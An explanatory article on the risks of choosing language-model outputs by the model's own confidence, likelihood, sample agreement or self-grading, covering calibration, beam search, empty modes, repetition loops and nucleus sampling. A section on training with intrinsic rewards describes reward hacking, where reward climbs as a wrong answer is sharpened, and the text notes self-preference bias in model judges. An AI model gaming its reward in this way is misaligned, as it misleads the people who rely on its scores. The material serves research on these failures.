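# Risks of selecting outputs by a model's own confidence or self-assessment

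## What does it mean to select an output by the model's own confidence?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can write many different answers to the same question, so there has to be a way to choose between them. People can read the answers and tests can check them, but reading is slow and tests need a known right answer. An easier method is to use numbers from the model itself. The system keeps the answer that the model assigned the highest probability, wrote with the most certainty, reached most often, or graded highest when prompted. Developers also use these numbers in training, by rewarding a model for outputs that it scores highly. Some of this training is for alignment, which means making a model's behaviour follow human goals.

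### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing this as predicting the "next best word". The model produces a probability for every token, and picking one of them is a separate decision.

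Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives its sequence likelihood. For a prompt $x$ and an output made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

An output's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product soon becomes tiny, so researchers usually report its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the tokens are probable on average. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token probability 1, and a perplexity of 10 means the tokens were on average as surprising as a pick from ten equally likely options.

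Total log-probability and average log-probability per token can rank two answers differently. A 3-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a higher total than a 30-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.95, but a lower average.

| | 3 tokens at 0.9 | 30 tokens at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.32 | −1.54 |
| Mean log-probability per token | −0.105 | −0.051 |
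| Perplexity | 1.11 | 1.05 |

The short answer's total likelihood is more than three times the long answer's, although the model assigned a higher probability to every token of the long answer. At 0.95 per token, an answer has a higher total likelihood than the short one only if it has six tokens or fewer. The long answer has the higher per-token mean. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers often normalise by length in this way to compare outputs of different lengths. However, padding an answer with tokens more probable than its current average raises its normalised score.

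Neither number depends on whether the answer is right. A model learns its probabilities by fitting a large body of text, and, as Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means "typical, not correct".

### How probabilities become text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it can miss the mode, which is the most probable complete output. Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding takes A and produces an output with probability 0.24, while the best output through B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs. At each step it extends each of them by every possible next token and keeps the $k$ most probable results, so with $k = 2$ it finds the path through B. Very wide beams come close to the mode, but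 *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys evidence that the most probable outputs are often repetitive or even empty, a failure usually called degeneration.

Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The system divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.

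Best-of-N selection draws N finished outputs, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer might be a set of software tests or a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. It can also be the model that wrote the outputs, in which case nobody has to supply labels.

The meaning of a model's confidence depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so its probabilities estimate how common a piece of text is in its context. An instruction-tuned model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is trained further to respond to requests. Developers usually show it example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people preferred.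 After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities also reflect whatever earned the reward.

### Four kinds of self-assessment

| Signal | What it computes | What it assumes about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The probability the model gives to the output's tokens, in total or per token | Good outputs are ones the model finds probable |
| Certainty scores | How concentrated the next-token distributions were, averaged over the output | Good outputs come from steps where few tokens competed |
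| Agreement among samples | The share of the model's samples that reach the same answer | Right answers recur, while wrong ones scatter |
| Verdicts | The model's reply when asked to grade, compare or check outputs, or to state its confidence | The model can recognise quality in a finished output |

Likelihood and certainty scores diverge when sampling picks an unlikely token. If the model samples a token with probability 0.05 at a step where another token had probability 0.9, the likelihood falls sharply, but a certainty score stays high because it is computed from the whole distribution, regardless of which token was sampled. The best-known certainty score is self-certainty, which measures how far the distributions are from uniform. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) reports experiments in which scores of this type separated correct samples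 from incorrect ones better than the alternatives did.

Selecting by agreement usually means taking a majority vote, also known as self-consistency, in which the system keeps the final answer that most samples share. This requires a way to tell when two samples agree, which is easy for numbers, harder for sentences, and harder still for essays. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but are different strings of tokens.

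Verdicts don't require access to the model's probabilities. The model may state a number, such as "80% sure", or act as a model judge that scores outputs or picks the better of two. Wang and Zhang (2026) caution in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a stated number may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. A judge may also show self-preference bias, rating its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. One suspected contributor is self-recognition, the ability to tell its own outputs from others'.

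In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve "confidence" for the estimated probability that a specific answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. Uncertainty can help a system decide whether to answer a question, but because it describes the question and not a particular answer, it has the same value for every answer and cannot be used to rank them.

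### How well confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Two common measures are expected calibration error and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

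Base models do surprisingly well on one version of this test. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions for *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They drew 50 samples per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

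Their explanation depends on what each kind of training penalises. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its next-token prediction loss, so ordinary training tends to remove the error. Training that only maximises a reward does not correct the error in this way. Consistent with this explanation, the base version of Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences. Written-out reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

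Recent models differ in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested some newer models on a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol reported an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but underconfident, reporting an average of 89.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, reporting 97.8 and getting 84.3% right. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so the exact sizes of these gaps are unreliable.

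Small models' confidence can be much further from their accuracy, and different measures of that confidence can disagree. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small instruction-tuned models took a difficult ten-choice exam and stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions. Buyers of the largest models often cannot look up calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

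Good calibration is not enough to choose between answers. A model that reports 70% confidence on everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to rank its answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model's answer to a factual question was right. For Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. But when they used the probe to choose among samples for the same question, it did about as well as a majority vote. The probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer, so given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher only about 65% of the time, compared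 with 50% by chance.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Confidence is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want. A proxy can track quality well across ordinary outputs and still fail on the output with the highest score. Suppose 99 of every 100 samples get scores in line with their quality, and the other is a worthless loop of repeated text that outscores them all. The loops barely affect the average relation between score and quality. A single draw returns a loop 1% of the time, but best-of-10 returns one about 10% of the time, best-of-100 about 63%, and best-of-500 more than 99%.

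Drawing more outputs increases the selection pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure favours high scores. Goodhart's law describes the general problem, which is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ordinary noise in the scores is enough to cause trouble, even without a dramatic flaw like the loop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring output is likewise likely to have a score that is too high. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth et al., 2020) found that likelihood itself can fail as a proxy for quality, since human ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

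Harder selection does not always reduce true quality. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the scores, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. It may keep improving, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their method for finding the best N needs a set of outputs with known true quality as well as proxy scores, so it requires some of the labelling that self-scoring was supposed to avoid.

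### Selecting an output and training on the score

Best-of-N leaves the model as it was. Every output it returns is one that the model had already sampled, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a bound on how far the results can drift. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another. For best-of-N it is at most

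$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. The bound limits the overall shift but does not guarantee that the selected output is good. A rare faulty output with a high score can still be selected if the system draws enough samples to include it.

Training on the score changes the model's weights. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so an output that began as one sample in a hundred can become the model's usual answer. A reward that comes only from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its samples is called an intrinsic reward. Training on intrinsic rewards often produces sharpening, a shift of probability towards outputs the model already favours.

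Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of its samples and answer B in 40%, and training rewards each sample that matches the majority. The first updates make A more common. More of the next samples then match the majority, so the average reward goes up, and further updates make A more common still. This happens whether or not A is correct. If A is wrong, the reward rises while accuracy falls. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the reward increases without an improvement in what it is meant to measure.

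An external reward model can also be wrong, but its weights usually stay fixed during training. With an intrinsic reward, the model being trained also supplies the score, so the scoring changes as the model trains. Developers can instead score with a frozen copy of the original model. This keeps the scoring fixed, but the copy retains all of the original's errors, and training can still exploit them.

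## What does a model write when made to produce its most probable text?

Ordinary sampling almost never produces a model's mode, which is its single most probable text. If the top token has probability 0.8 at every step, the chance of picking it 100 times in a row is about 2 in 10 billion. Aboulalaâ shows the same thing with a similar example. Finding the mode therefore requires a search. Researchers first searched for it in machine translation, where the most probable output looked like a safe target because the source sentence largely determines what the output should mean.

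### Translations get worse as the search improves

Older translation systems, which assembled sentences from stored phrases, used beams of 100 to 500 partial translations, and wider beams usually gave better results. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested a range of beam widths for neural systems on eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality rose to a peak and then fell as the beam widened, even though wider beams found translations with higher likelihood. The best width was 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian.

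Translation quality can fall steeply as the beam widens. Researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, with a penalty for translations that are too short. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) translated 1,000 sentences from English to French. The BLEU score fell from 36.42 with a beam of 5 to 36.30 with 10, 32.83 with 100 and 14.66 with 500.

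The main fault is that the translations get shorter. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, traced this to two combined effects. A wider beam holds more partial translations, including less likely ones, so it is more likely to contain one that produces the end-of-sentence token early. Among completed candidates, the short ones then tend to have the highest likelihood. When Yang and colleagues predicted the right length from the source sentence and rewarded candidates for reaching it, quality kept rising as the beam widened.

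### The most probable translation is often empty

Even a beam of 500 covers only a tiny part of all possible translations, so these experiments did not identify the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found it exactly in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Every added token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Their program starts with the likelihood of the translation that beam search found, then explores other translations one token at a time. It abandons a partial translation as soon as its likelihood drops below that of the best complete translation so far. The best complete translation at the end of the search is therefore certain to be the mode.

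They ran this on 2,169 English news sentences with a model that translated into German.

| Search method | BLEU | Output length relative to human translation | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence token. Beam search gave good translations because it failed to find these empty outputs. Making the beam ten times wider barely changed how often it missed the most probable translation, which it still did for 53.6% of sentences. The most probable translation was empty more often for long inputs, including almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. In three other translation models, two of them with different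 architectures, it was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences.

Banning the empty output did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations were still less than half its length. Dividing the log-likelihood by length worked much better. Exact search with this division is slower, and they ran it on 48.3% of the sentences. On those, it scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 27.2 for exact search without the division. Beam search, which is approximate, scored slightly higher at 37.0 with a width of 10 and no division.

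Results from other experiments differ on how fully length normalisation fixes this problem. Koehn and Knowles found that it moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped with wider beams. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (2021) reports no drop with normalisation for beams of up to 800, in French-to-English translation and in speech recognition. The benefit seems to depend on the system and the data.

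General-purpose language models can have empty modes too. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) adapted the exact search to the base model LLaMA-7B and gave it 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. Fine-tuning LLaMA on full example answers made empty modes much rarer. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two models fine-tuned this way.

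Some of the non-empty modes were correct, especially for questions with a single factual answer. Others were useless. LLaMA's mode often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output". Blocking one bad output can also promote another. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when the empty response was blocked in a second search of LLaMA-7B, 17.2% of the most probable responses were the string `\end{code}`, a LaTeX typesetting command.

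### Longer passages fall into loops

In translation, the source text limits what the output can say. A model that continues a story or an article has far more freedom, and searching for high-likelihood text produces a different kind of failure. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) studied this failure in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, using GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. For each method of choosing tokens, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a real web page.

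Their best-known example starts from a news item about a scientist who discovers a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 began plausibly with a study in a scientific journal by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over. With a width of 64 or more, both GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL stopped immediately after the prompt, so a wide enough beam again led to an empty output.

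The human continuations had an average perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2 Large, compared with 1.50 for greedy decoding and 1.48 for beam search with a width of 16. These perplexities correspond to a typical token probability of about 0.08 for the human text and 0.68 for the beam-search text. Over 100 tokens, that difference makes the beam-search text about $10^{92}$ times as probable as the human text.

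Holtzman and colleagues also counted the passages that ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated three or more times. They found this in 73.66% of greedy passages and 28.94% of beam-search passages, but only 0.28% of human ones. Wider beams produced fewer of these repetitive endings, largely because their outputs were shorter.

These perplexities show that the human continuations, which were good, had a much lower likelihood than the beam search output. A stronger search would have moved further away from them, so likelihood cannot be defended as a target by arguing that beam search missed better text with an even higher score.

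Loops are hard to escape because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues gave the model a phrase repeated several times and found that its probability rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, whether short or long, and even for phrases they had sampled at random instead of taking from human text. After a few repetitions, another one is far more probable than anything new.

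This feedback also undermines length normalisation, which helped in translation. Suppose a passage begins with 10 tokens that each have probability 0.3, then falls into a loop whose tokens each have probability 0.95. The geometric mean of its token probabilities, which determines perplexity, is 0.3 after the opening, about 0.53 after 10 tokens of looping and about 0.85 after 90. The score improves as long as the loop continues, so dividing by length gives long loops higher scores than text that keeps introducing new information.

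### Where human ratings start to fall

Beam search and exact search only show what happens near the top of the likelihood scale. To cover the rest, Zhang and colleagues took 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying likelihoods and asked 146 crowdworkers to rate them from "Terrible" to "High Quality". All the continuations were 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the result. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers called the likelihood trap.

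One of their prompts was a news item about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that had won its first four games of the 2015 season. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −74 discussed the team's performance and named one of its top players. Another, with a log-likelihood of −14, began with a reasonable phrase about the team's position in its division and then copied the beginning of the prompt. GPT-2 gave the second continuation a probability about $10^{26}$ times that of the first. A continuation of a different prompt, with a log-likelihood of −229, was a string of garbled names and an email address. Low likelihood was a good sign of nonsense, but continuations with very high likelihood tended to be repetitive.

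Best-of-N selection can reach the trap without elaborate search. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, about 0.5% of ordinary samples had a log-likelihood above −58. At that rate, a group of 100 samples has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. When it does, selection by likelihood picks such a sample, as it did with the rare loops in the earlier example.

An obvious response is to exclude the outputs with the highest likelihoods and favour the most probable of the rest. Zhang and colleagues did this with a decoder called selective sampling. It draws a complete continuation from the model, rejects it if its log-likelihood is above a cutoff, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that increases with its likelihood. This works like applying a low temperature to whole outputs, which can differ from lowering the temperature at each token. Suppose a model has four possible outputs.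 Two start with token A and have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and two start with token B and have probabilities of 0.25 each. A and B are equally probable as first tokens, so no temperature setting at that step can favour either. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole outputs squares their probabilities and rescales them, which raises the combined probability of the outputs starting with A from 50% to 58%.

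Selective sampling did worse than temperature sampling and every other common method that Zhang and colleagues compared it with at matched levels of diversity. The comparison used nearly 10,000 samples and more than 38,000 paired ratings. One reason they suggest is that they used the same cutoff for every prompt, although the likelihood of ordinary continuations varies a lot between prompts. The cutoff removed almost nothing for some prompts, while for others it removed nearly half the samples and left the worse ones.

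The other reason is that two continuations can have the same total likelihood but spread it differently over their tokens. A sentence of very predictable words with one absurd word can have the same total as a sentence whose words are all moderately probable. Methods that work token by token tend to avoid the absurd word, but a score for the whole output can't distinguish the two sentences. To test this idea, Zhang and colleagues paired samples from common decoders with samples of equal total likelihood drawn directly from the model. Raters clearly preferred samples from temperature sampling at 0.7 to their matched samples, but the results for other decoders were more ambiguous.

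*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reaches a similar view of likelihood from a test on answers to mathematics and common-sense questions. The test labelled an answer correct if its log-probability was above a threshold. The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose from very low values, but less accurate once it passed −1.0. The paper concludes that probability is better for filtering out bad answers than as a target to maximise. This is weaker evidence for a trap than the human ratings, because a strict threshold also mislabels correct answers that fall below it, so accuracy could fall even if the most probable answers were the best ones.

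### Nucleus sampling

Drawing tokens from the model's full distribution avoids most loops, but for the unicorn prompt it produced a rambling passage about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together get picked fairly often. Once picked, a strange word becomes part of the context for everything after it.

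An existing remedy was top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. The trouble is that $k$ stays the same at every step. Hundreds of words might reasonably follow "She bought a", but very few follow "The United States of". A small $k$ makes the first case bland, and a large $k$ lets unsuitable words into the second. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which lets the number of candidates vary. At each step, it does the following:

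1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches a chosen value $p$, such as 0.9.
3. Discard all the other tokens.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1, and draw a token at random.

Suppose the candidates are "mat" at 0.50, "floor" at 0.25, "sofa" at 0.12, "bed" at 0.06, and thousands of others that share the remaining 0.07. With $p = 0.9$, the first three tokens add up to only 0.87, so the system also keeps "bed", which brings the total to 0.93. After rescaling, the four probabilities are about 0.54, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.06. If "mat" had a probability of 0.95, it would be the only token kept.

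Holtzman and colleagues judged each method by how closely its text matched human text, so they looked for a perplexity near that of human text (12.38) rather than the lowest possible one. They also used HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's likelihoods. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed. A classifier then tried to tell human passages from generated ones using only the ratings and likelihoods. The score is higher when the classifier makes more errors.

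| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling had the best HUSE score, but top-k with a large $k$ came close. Both scores are for versions of the methods that mix in 10% of the full distribution. Without this change, discarded tokens have a probability of zero, which pushed the scores to almost zero. In a separate comparison by Zhang and colleagues, raters preferred nucleus sampling to top-k and temperature sampling when the settings favoured quality over variety, but found little difference when the settings favoured variety.

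Discarding the tail excludes words that human writers sometimes choose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked which tokens in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles five open models could have produced under different sampling rules. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ excluded about 8% of the tokens, and top-k with $k = 10$ excluded about 18%. At most positions the writer's token was the model's most probable or second most probable, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a minority of tokens ranked much lower. Rules that keep every token above a minimum probability excluded only 4% to 5% at their most permissive settings.

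Users of some recent models can no longer adjust how the model samples its text. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings. It lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Unlikelihood training

Nucleus sampling leaves the model's probabilities as they are, so a loop remains the most probable text even if the system rarely writes it. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the probabilities themselves. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens that should not come next. At step $t$ the loss is

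$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x_t$ is the correct token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $C$ is the set of unwanted tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the passage, apart from the correct one. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token with probability 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds only about 0.1. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations, and training penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase.

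Welleck and colleagues tested this on a model trained on Wikipedia articles. With beam search, 52.3% of the four-word sequences in the original model's continuations were repeats. After both stages of unlikelihood training, this fell to 1.3%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, rose only slightly on held-out articles, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's beam-search text to the original's 82% of the time. They also preferred it to nucleus sampling from the original model 59% of the time, but this difference was not statistically significant. A small group of language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling 83% of the time.

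High likelihood became a better guide to quality after this training, but only because the researchers already knew that repetition was the fault and could detect it automatically. They based the penalty on their own rule about repeated words, which the model's likelihoods would not have provided.

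## Why is the most probable text so poor?

A language model's most probable output often doesn't resemble good human writing, even though the model learns by predicting text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the way people write, the huge number of possible outputs, faults in the models or faults in the training data. The cause matters when selecting outputs by likelihood, because faults in the models might disappear as models improve, but the other causes could affect even a perfectly trained model.

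### People avoid stating the obvious

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that human language is unpredictable by nature. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe how speakers try to be informative. A writer who always chose the most predictable next word would tell the reader very little. They found that human text rarely stayed highly probable for several tokens in a row before returning to less probable, more informative words. They therefore doubted that larger models trained in the same word-by-word way would solve the problem.

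In information theory, the surprisal of a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, and measures how much information the text carries. The average surprisal of texts drawn from a distribution is the distribution's entropy. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between probable and typical outcomes with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of about 7 in $10^{23}$. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, with a combined probability of about 8%. Someone flipping the coin will usually see close to 60 heads and practically never 100, so the most probable outcome can be atypical even when the probabilities are exactly right.

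Human text resembles the ordinary sequences of flips. Meister and colleagues compared the surprisal of each token in human text with the entropy of the model's distribution at that step, and the differences clustered around zero in three text-generation tasks. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) added human ratings of stories and summaries from several decoding methods. Human-written stories and the model's top-rated stories had a total surprisal close to the model's entropy, while the worst-rated stories tended to have a much lower surprisal. Texts whose surprisal was within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the others.

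Typical surprisal alone does not make a text good. Sampling from a model's full distribution produces typical surprisal almost by definition, and the results are often incoherent. *Locally Typical Sampling* attributes this to imperfections in the models and proposes a correction. At each step, the method keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy until their total probability reaches a chosen value. This can exclude the most probable token. Suppose one token has probability 0.3 and 70 others have probability 0.01 each. The entropy is about 5.2 bits. The top token has a surprisal of 1.7 bits and each of the others has 6.6 bits, which is closer to the entropy, so the method keeps the rarer tokens first.

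In practice this made little difference to quality. On story generation, the method's best average rating was 4.15, compared with 4.13 for the best settings of nucleus, top-k and temperature sampling and 4.12 for human-written stories. Each average had a standard error of about 0.02.

A related theory from cognitive science, uniform information density, holds that people prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional word "that" signals the coming clause, so no single word carries too much information. In their study of beam search, Meister and colleagues point out that an empty translation is very uneven in this sense, because it replaces many mildly surprising choices with a single highly surprising one, ending the sentence immediately. When they added penalties for uneven or high surprisal to the score used to choose translations,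 the BLEU score with a beam of 500 rose from 14.66 to as much as 36.35.

But the penalties that measured evenness most directly helped least, perhaps because they did not also penalise high surprisal. Evenness also doesn't explain loops, because a phrase repeated for the twentieth time has very even surprisal. Holtzman and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in human text than in beam-search text.

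### The mode represents almost none of the distribution

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that researchers were judging translation models by their most probable translation, which the models would hardly ever produce when sampled. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drew 1,000 translations of every test sentence. On average, the distinct translations in each set accounted for 7% to 9% of the total probability for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For 46.7% of the sentences translated from English to German, all 1,000 samples were different.

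Empty translations were rare among these samples. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those that did usually had only one. In a separate comparison on text similar to the training data, samples matched the length and word statistics of human translations better than beam search outputs did. The most probable translation can therefore be empty even when the model's distribution consists mostly of reasonable translations.

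Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses more of the distribution. It draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar to the rest on average. An empty translation scores badly, however probable it is, because it resembles none of the other samples.

| Average METEOR score on test sentences | German | Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
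| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, 30 samples | 34.4 | 26.0 |

METEOR measures similarity to a human translation, and higher scores are better. The new method scored higher than beam search where the distributions were most spread out, but lower for German. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which also used METEOR to measure the similarity between samples.

Low probability alone cannot explain why the mode is bad. When a distribution is very spread out, every output has a tiny probability, including the good ones. If chance decided which plausible translation was most probable, the mode would usually be an ordinary translation. Something must therefore be making bad outputs more probable than good ones. *Making the Most of your Model* accepts that the mode is unrepresentative, but treats the cause of bad modes as a separate question.

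### Faults in the models

One possible cause is a training technique called label smoothing. Ordinary training treats the next token in the training text as the only correct one. Label smoothing spreads a small part of the target probability over all the other tokens in the vocabulary. One of these is the end-of-sentence token, which produces an empty translation if it comes first. If the technique spreads 10% of the probability over 32,000 tokens, the end-of-sentence token gets about 3 in a million. A model that matches this target gives an empty translation a higher probability than a 30-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.65.

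Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, measured the effect on English-to-German translation.

| Training | Sentences with an empty mode | BLEU with beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with label smoothing | 64.70% | 27.22 |
| Without label smoothing | 34.85% | 26.76 |
| Standard, plus machine-written translations of the training sentences | 0.93% | 28.06 |

Training choices can evidently change the mode greatly while hardly affecting the translations that users would see. But label smoothing cannot be the whole cause, because the most probable translation was still empty for more than a third of the sentences after it was removed. The machine-written translations may have helped by making the training data less varied, in which case the improvement came from an easier task as well as a better model.

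Yan and colleagues also found each model's ten most probable translations and ranked them by an automatic estimate of quality. The models' rankings of these ten agreed with the quality rankings about as well as random orderings would, though the models did clearly better than chance at ranking random samples. Yan and colleagues treat the poor ranking of the top ten as a model error, but a model could rank translations this way without having learned anything wrong, because training teaches it how often people write each translation, and the most common translation is not always the best.

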